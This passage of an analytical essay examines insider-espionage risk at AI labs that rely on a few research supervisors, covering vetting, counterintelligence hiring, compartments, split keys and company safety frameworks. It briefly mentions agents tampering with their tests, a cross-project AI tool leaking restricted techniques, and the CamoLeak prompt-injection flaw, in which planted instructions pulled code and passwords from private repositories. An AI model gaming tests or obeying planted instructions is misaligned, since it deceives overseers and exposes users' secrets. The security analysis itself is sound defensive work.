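The limits on background information matter more. According to Gekker and colleagues, a standard commercial check covers criminal records and past employment, while a clearance investigation also covers finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. They think commercial checks can't show whether someone is vulnerable to blackmail or in touch with a foreign intelligence service. An applicant who lies to government investigators may also face legal penalties, while one who lies to a company mostly risks losing the job.

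California, where most leading US labs have their headquarters, adds a procedural obstacle. When an employer pays an outside firm to investigate someone's character or background, state law requires the employer to tell the person what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded a group that works against economic espionage, criticized this law in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). According to Just Security, he argued that it can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment.

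Lyons has a point, because a spy could learn from the report what investigators had noticed. But at any plausible base rate of spying, most people with a worrying report will be loyal, and a copy is their best chance of correcting a mistake. A compromise would be to show candidates the factual claims but withhold the methods and sources.

### Clearances for people outside government

Several proposals would bring vetting at labs closer to a government clearance. The SL5 draft uses a "Private SF-86", named after the long form that applicants for US clearances fill in, but limited to information a private company can lawfully get. At the two highest levels, investigators also interview the candidate and people who know them. Staff at higher levels accept more duties, such as reporting foreign contacts and giving notice of travel, and those at the top also accept restrictions on what they do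 after leaving.

The draft assigns levels by access to AI models above a certain capability and to critical infrastructure. This may not suit a lab with few supervisors, because someone could know ten valuable insights without having access to a model's weights. The draft treats AI research as an asset worth protecting, so a lab could reasonably add a person's reach across its research to the criteria and put such a supervisor near the top.

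Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting is inherently limited, and ask whether any lab can reach the standard without government help. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the government could grant security clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, or carry out selected parts of the investigation, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without granting a clearance.

The US government has begun to move in the second direction. A presidential memorandum from June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*. The listed forms of support include help with vetting personnel. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only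 a recommendation about access. This would avoid some of the problems with California law, but a person who lost access would find the decision very hard to challenge.

Good information may not flow readily both ways between companies and the government. Military investigators say they are helping companies guard against foreign spies, but some executives say the help is often one-sided (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage*). A lab that reports its suspicions and hears nothing back can't learn which of its alarms were false.

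Government help with vetting makes most sense for a small group. An agency that already has a backlog of clearances could vet six supervisors at each of ten labs without much trouble, but not thousands of researchers. However, the agency would be using methods that missed Snowden, Schulte and Teixeira, and a lab may watch people less closely once they have a clearance.

### What the labs have hired

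AI companies have recently spent a good deal of money on this work. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence jobs in the first ten and a half months of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, according to the workforce tracker Revelio Labs, cited in Ma (2026), *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before. Most counterintelligence jobs at AI companies pay $200,000 to $500,000.

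If all of Anthropic's 56 hires stayed, there would be about one for every 54 employees at the company's December 2025 size. The company has grown since then, and some of the hires probably deal mainly with outside threats. But if even half of them focused on 100 supervisors, each hire would cover fewer than four people, which is closer attention than almost any employer gives its staff.

Many of the new people come from US intelligence agencies or other parts of government. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, Constantin reported. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. They bring experience of foreign intelligence services, which most technology companies lack. Ma quotes a former Secret Service agent who says demand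 for people with relevant experience exceeds supply, so smaller labs may have to manage without them.

Experience may not be enough when the person under suspicion is powerful. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time a security officer raises concerns about a new relationship, an executive may be too emotionally involved to listen. He recommends giving others a way to intervene. The same applies to a lab's few supervisors, who will be senior, busy and hard to replace. A security officer may need a week of meetings to suspend one of them, even if suspending a junior researcher takes only an hour.

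Hiring figures show effort, but the labs have not published detection rates. In April 2026 two senators wrote to nine AI companies to ask, among other things, how they detect and guard against Chinese espionage (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector*, 2026). A useful answer would include how many test thefts the company staged, how many it caught, and how many loyal people it investigated over the same period.

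A count of suspects would be much less useful, because a low count can mean that the checks missed people. In the Council's example, the lenient test flagged only 41 of 10,000 people and missed eight of the ten spies. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests that a low number of flagged individuals can support a lab's case that it is safe, if its vetting is thorough and it has strong deterrents. But a low number is reassuring only when the lab can also show that its checks would have caught a spy.

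### Privacy, nationality and whistleblowers

People subject to these checks have several reasons to object, starting with privacy. A clearance-style investigation can cover their debts, medical treatment and friendships, and intensive monitoring covers most of what they do at work. The Council warned that polygraph screening could lead to credible claims that agencies were infringing civil liberties for too little benefit. Those who favour closer checks reply that only a few people would face the most intrusive ones, in return for unusual access and pay. That is fair to someone who applies for such a job knowing the terms, but less fair to a researcher whose existing job turns into one after the lab automates, and who has to accept the checks or leave.

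Checks can also fall most heavily on foreign staff. Just Security, citing Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing two of its models to any foreign person, including those in the United States. The company shut off access to both models for everyone, including its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the rule on June 30.

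Excluding a nationality would also leave much of the risk. Suppose 10 of a lab's 100 supervisors come from a country whose government presses its citizens to spy, and that this pressure makes each of them three times as likely to be compromised as any other supervisor. If the lab removed all ten, it would lose a tenth of its supervisors, but the expected number of spies would fall by only a quarter. A foreign intelligence service could then target the other 90. Of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, only Fuchs was born outside the United States.

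Just Security proposes screening for conduct and connections instead. It cites export rules for military technology that let a company screen employees for regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their governments' agents, or business and financial ties there. These are better evidence than nationality, but they still count against people with family abroad, who travel and call home for innocent reasons. A lab should at least compare how often its checks flag loyal people from different backgrounds, although with six supervisors the numbers would be too small to reveal a bias.

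Labs could also lose good people. The Council worried that polygraphs would drive away staff with scarce skills, and Gekker and colleagues warn that overly restrictive vetting can slow research and make a lab less attractive to such staff. Matching the checks to each person's access limits these harms, since most employees would notice little change. But in a concentrated lab, the few who would notice are the people the lab most needs to keep, and a rival with laxer rules may hire them.

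The objection that monitoring deters whistleblowers is harder to answer. A supervisor who reads transcripts from other projects, saves copies and talks to someone outside the company looks much like a spy, but may be collecting evidence that the lab has hidden a dangerous failure. As the lab gets better at detecting spies, it also gets better at detecting whistleblowers. With 400 researchers, dozens of people could have made a report to a regulator, but with four supervisors, managers could probably guess who did.

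A lab could let staff send evidence to named government agencies through a reporting channel whose records the lab's own investigators can't open. Outsiders could also control some of the monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists both whistleblowers and employee-monitoring software overseen by inspectors among the ways to check that organizations obey limits on AI research. If inspectors had to approve each request to look at a named supervisor's activity, managers would find it harder to look for critics under the pretext of looking for spies, though the inspectors would need vetting too.

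## Expert judgement: can a few supervisors be kept in separate compartments?

Vetting and monitoring will miss some compromised supervisors, so a lab also has to limit what any one of them can take, usually by dividing its research into compartments. The RAND report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues gives the most detailed guidance on compartmentalising AI techniques, based largely on the judgement of 20 experts.

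### Twenty experts and 44 routes of attack

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, which ten of the 20 experts attended. The other ten contributed separately. The experts rated how feasible each route of attack would be for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state operation with 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. They also rated how well packages of defences would work, and the researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find packages that were too weak or stronger than necessary.

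Seven of the 44 routes on the final list work through people: bribery, extortion, seduction, planting a trained spy as a job applicant, pressuring the whole company, approaching former employees, and elicitation. The workshop participants consistently gave this group the highest priority. They thought even an amateur could exploit a former employee or trick a current one, because such attacks depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

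Only one of the 20 was listed as an expert in AI research, and one in AI safety. Eight worked in security engineering or security leadership, and three specialized in human intelligence attacks. This group can judge well how a spy would approach a supervisor, but is less able to judge how much a supervisor needs to see to do good research.

The ratings also come from a workshop held 14 months before Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published them in July 2026. People still led nearly all AI research at the time of the workshop, so the experts were probably picturing labs full of human researchers. Readers also can't see how closely the experts agreed, because the appendix that their report cites for the full scores is about compartments instead.

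### What each level asks of staff

The report's five security levels are cumulative, and each matches one class of attacker. They are benchmarks for comparison, and RAND warns against using them as a compliance checklist. The table lists the measures that matter most to supervisors and administrators.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main changes for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Confidentiality agreements cover techniques, but any employee who logs in may still be able to open any team's work |
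| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Managers share sensitive research only with people who need it; leavers go through a formal exit process |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software enforces named compartments; administrators get extra rights only for a stated task and a short time |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | The most sensitive insights need two people to open them; each compartment has its own encryption keys; staff report relationships and take compulsory holidays |
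| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody in a top compartment works in another one; staff need government clearance or something equivalent, and can't work remotely |

Level 3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees and industrial spies. A trained agent of a foreign state is harder to detect, so level 4 relies on compartments to confine the agent to one area of research. Level 5 adds clearances to keep such agents out. RAND says only that a level 5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the strongest attacks.

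Some of these measures conflict. Compulsory holidays help expose a thief, because whoever fills in may notice something odd. But that person needs access to the same records, so each compartment gains another person who could misuse that access.

At level 5, moving even a small piece of information between compartments is slow. In the report's running example, the researcher who wants to know how a training recipe depends on the data no longer knows who works on that recipe. The question goes through an office whose staff can handle requests but not technical content. Two people inside the recipe's compartment write an answer that leaves out the recipe, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it across on removable media under a two-person rule.

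### Agreement on the need, dispute over the cost

The experts strongly agreed that protecting techniques requires compartments, and that insiders and human spying are among the main risks. They also largely agreed on what belongs in levels 1 and 2. They disagreed about physical protections such as soundproofed and electronically shielded rooms. Most experts with intelligence backgrounds thought these protections were essential against states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

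The sharpest dispute was over lost productivity. Experts on both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would substantially reduce productivity. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the lost productivity for a particular company, and the study has no measurements that would settle this.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that strict compartments slow a lab's research by 20 percent, so that it loses 2.4 months of progress a year. If a theft would give a rival ten months of progress, about as long as OpenAI kept o1 secret, the compartments would have to reduce the yearly chance of that theft by 24 percentage points to make up for the loss. At Dean's starting rate of 0.5 percent, the chance that at least one of four supervisors is compromised is only 2 percent. Even at ten times that rate, the chance is 19 percent, which is still less than the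 reduction needed.

On these numbers, a lab that cares only about its lead over a rival shouldn't adopt level 5. The 20 percent slowdown is a guess, though, and a smaller one could reverse the result. A government would also count harms that the lab's calculation leaves out, such as a hostile state using a stolen technique to build weapons. This is a reason to expect labs to choose less protection than governments would like, unless somebody requires or pays for more.

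A lab also can't wait until the threat is obvious, because secure buildings and vetting programmes for security level 5 can take years to set up, according to RAND. But in AI 2027's forecast, the fictional lab separates its staff into silos within months.

### Forty projects in eight compartments

Automated research is efficient partly because one person can direct many projects and carry lessons between them. Level 5 restricts this, but only for the most sensitive compartments, and it still lets a person work in a "tightly related set" of them. It also sets no maximum size for a compartment. The 40-project lab could therefore call each supervisor's ten projects one compartment and keep its four supervisors, each of whom could still expose 25 percent of the research.

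To halve that share, the lab could create eight compartments of five projects each. Every compartment would need two supervisors of its own, so that one could check the other, and a deputy to cover for illness and holidays. The lab would then need 24 people, each able to expose 12.5 percent of the projects.

The middle column of the table shows the original four compartments with the same three-person staffing. All the probabilities assume that 0.5 percent of people are compromised, that they act independently and that one person can open a compartment's records alone. They exclude administrators.

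| | 4 supervisors, 10 projects each | 4 compartments of 10, three people each | 8 compartments of 5, three people each |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 12 | 24 |
| Share one person can expose | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| People who can open each project | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one compromised insider | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| Expected share of records lost | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Chance of losing at least a quarter | 2% | 6% | 0.6% |

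Moving from four people to 24 triples the expected loss, because three people, rather than one, can open each project. Smaller compartments mainly protect against a large loss. A thief who wants a quarter of the research needs accomplices in two compartments, so the chance of losing that much falls from 2 percent to 0.6 percent.

The extra people are much more useful if the lab makes them check each other. If two of a compartment's three people are needed to open its records, the chance that the lab loses any compartment's records falls from 11 percent to about one in 1,700. Even if a spy who has recruited one person also recruits a second person one time in ten, the chance of a loss is only about 1.2 percent.

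This rule protects files, but two supervisors who open a report together will both remember what it says, and either can repeat it to others. Each pair also runs only five projects, so both supervisors will probably know those projects in more detail than a supervisor of ten would. A lab whose most valuable secrets are as short as the Chinchilla finding therefore gains little from the second key, and three people could leak each secret instead of one.

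A lab could need fewer supervisors if it used strict compartments only for its most valuable projects. Suppose five of its 40 projects hold half of the total value. If three people supervise those five as one compartment, and four others divide the remaining 35 between them, the lab needs only seven people. Each of the three could then expose half of the total value, and each of the four could expose an eighth. If each of the five valuable projects had its own three supervisors instead, none of them could expose more than about a tenth, but the lab would need 19 people. Both arrangements require the lab to pick out the five projects before their results are in, which is often impossible in research.

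### What is lost when nobody sees across projects

Ideas from different projects sometimes work only in combination. A new way of ordering training data from project 17 might fail with the lab's usual training method but succeed with one from project 31. Forty projects make 780 possible pairs. If four supervisors each oversee ten projects, 180 of those pairs, or 23 percent, have both projects under the same supervisor. With eight compartments of five projects each, only 80 pairs, or 10 percent, fall within the same compartment. A lab can keep more of the useful pairs together by grouping related projects, but it can't plan for combinations that nobody has thought of yet.

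Compartments may also waste computing power repeating each other's failed experiments, because each one's records are closed to the other seven. The separation also makes safety problems harder to recognize. If agents in three compartments tamper with their tests in the same way, the supervisors in each may dismiss it as an isolated fault.

Written summaries can restore some of the overview, but preparing them takes staff time. If the lab handles 40 requests for information a week, and each takes two people half a day, answering them occupies eight people full time, equal to a third of the number of supervisors and deputies. The security officers who review the answers would add to that total.

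Someone also has to merge the successful ideas into the main training run, and that person sees the best results from every compartment, which may be most of what a thief wants. The person who divides computing power among the projects needs less information, perhaps only each project's score and how much computing power it uses. For most techniques, sharing this information is harmless if the scores come without an explanation of how the team achieved them.

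Agents are much easier to separate than people. A lab can run a fresh copy of the same model in each compartment and erase its working memory when the project ends, and the copies won't meet outside work, as people do at conferences. A lab may be tempted to let one more agent read everything and pass each supervisor only the relevant lessons.

### AI tools that cross compartments

That agent would need permission to read all 40 projects, so it could leak restricted techniques just as a coding assistant that searches the whole codebase could. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, this could happen by accident, or because someone with ordinary access deliberately asked the right questions.

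Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions* (2026) gives the example of a single government AI system that indexes documents at several levels of classification. When an analyst asks a question, the system finds a highly relevant document above the analyst's clearance and uses it to write a summary. The analyst never opens the document but still learns secrets from it. The article's remedy is to label every document, and every fragment that the system can search, with its classification, its compartment and the people allowed to read it. For this to work, the system has to check those labels before it retrieves anything.

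Labels on files don't control what a model learned in training. If the lab trains its research agent on the records of all 40 projects, the agent may reproduce a technique from any of them without opening a file. From security level 2 up, RAND wants companies to review any use of sensitive insights as training data and to deploy the resulting model only within the same security boundary. Read strictly, this would require a lab with eight compartments to train eight separate models, none of which would benefit from the other compartments' failures.

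Attackers can also manipulate these tools. RAND cites CamoLeak, a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat coding assistant. Researchers showed in 2025 that the flaw let an attacker use planted instructions to extract code and passwords from a victim's private repositories. At level 4, developers who handle sensitive insights may not use assistants that send data to an outside company. A leading AI lab can comply more easily than most employers because it has its own models.

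### Administrators without the keys

Separating the supervisors achieves little if one administrator can open all eight compartments. One remedy is to replace permanent permission to read records with temporary, logged access, which RAND introduces at level 3.

These rights limit what an administrator can take at any one time much more than what they can take in a year. Suppose an administrator does 60 repairs a year, and each repair opens one of the 40 projects at random. The administrator can open only one project at a time, or 2.5 percent of the total. But by the end of the year, they will have opened about 31 different projects, each with a legitimate reason in the log.

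Most of those openings are unnecessary if the lab encrypts the records and keeps the keys from its administrators. A separate service, run by different people, can hold the keys and release each compartment's key only to that compartment's approved users and programs. The people who run this service can't read the records either, unless they also get the files. Because level 4 gives each compartment its own keys, a thief with one compartment's keys can unlock only five of the 40 projects.

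This follows a principle in the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers. The brief recommends dividing duties so that no single person can carry out operations with a broad effect on a system, and requiring two or more administrators for security-critical tasks.

A lab can implement that second recommendation through its secret keys. RAND's level 3 includes a method that splits a key into shares, so that a minimum number of holders must act together to use it. If any two of three holders can use the key, the lab can still open its records when one is ill. If each holder is unavailable on one day in ten, at least two of the three are available 97 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a lab that has two holders and needs both. If each holder has a 0.5 percent chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that at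 least two of the three are compromised is about one in 13,000.

Running projects remain the weak point, because agents need readable records. RAND recommends assembling the sensitive parts of a job only when it runs and removing them afterwards. At level 4, the operating system also stops even privileged users in one compartment from reading another compartment's files or inspecting its running programs. An administrator who can alter the operating system might switch that protection off, so a second person must approve such changes too. Introducing two-person control takes persistence, and the NSA had only partly done it three years after Snowden's leaks.

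### What companies and laws say about insiders

RAND's security levels are voluntary. AI companies publish their own safety frameworks, but these mostly address catastrophic misuse and the theft of model weights, so they may not cover a supervisor who leaks ten training techniques.

Anthropic has been unusually clear about which insiders its defences leave out. Its ASL-3 security standard is one of the protections it introduced for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Until May 2025, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, Anthropic revised it to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026). The wider exclusion would cover a supervisor working for a foreign intelligence service.

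The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and commits the company to keeping its ASL-3 protections at least as strong as they are now. That doesn't by itself extend the protections to cover the excluded insiders. The policy's recommendations for the whole industry go much further. Under these, once AI can replace a company's researchers or dramatically speed up progress, the company should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the widest access couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe, and its controls should restrain everyone up to the chief executive.

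Including the chief executive is sensible, because two-person control is weak against someone who can dismiss both people. A lab could give one share of each key to someone only the board can remove. But Anthropic commits to something close to these recommendations only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model. It doesn't promise to follow them regardless of what its competitors do.

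The company says it plans to collect logs of all critical AI development in one place and have AI search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by employees and by AI systems. This could catch a supervisor who steals slowly from several projects. But the logs would cover the whole lab, and the people who run the system or investigate its alerts could end up with more access than any supervisor, so the logs need at least as much protection as the research.

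Anthropic's older plans, from October 2024, included clearance levels and compartments for training methods and settings, but reserved the stricter controls, temporary access and approval by several people, for model weights. A lab that relies on a few supervisors has reason to extend those stricter controls to its best techniques.

OpenAI's promises are harder to assess. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 15, 2025 requires security controls during development for models that reach its "Critical" capability level, whether or not the company releases them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* welcomes this requirement but finds the details of the controls vague or missing. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* thought the security principles for the lower "High" level pointed in a good direction, but lacked accountability and were too general to show how secure the company would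 be. In August 2026, Abdullahi, in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, was waiting to see whether the framework's next version would make that summer's emergency safeguards permanent.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts security at the leading companies at roughly level 3 on RAND's separate scale for model weights. That level is meant to stop both crime syndicates and insiders. The rating may be too high for insiders, because Anthropic's standard left many of them out.

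Legal requirements have added a second set of documents. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 to explain how its practices fit the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). It serves as both the safety framework that California requires and the company's public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders. The European code calls for signatories to state which attackers their security should stop, and the list must include insiders. Both the act and the code mainly concern protecting models, and neither specifies how many research projects one supervisor may see.

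Outside checks on all this are limited. California's attorney general can sue a company for breaking its published framework, but the law doesn't require an independent audit. Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report only if the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out important information. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive a nearly complete version of the report.

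Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The review doesn't cover results, so a reviewer could confirm that every report came out on time without testing whether an administrator can open a compartment.
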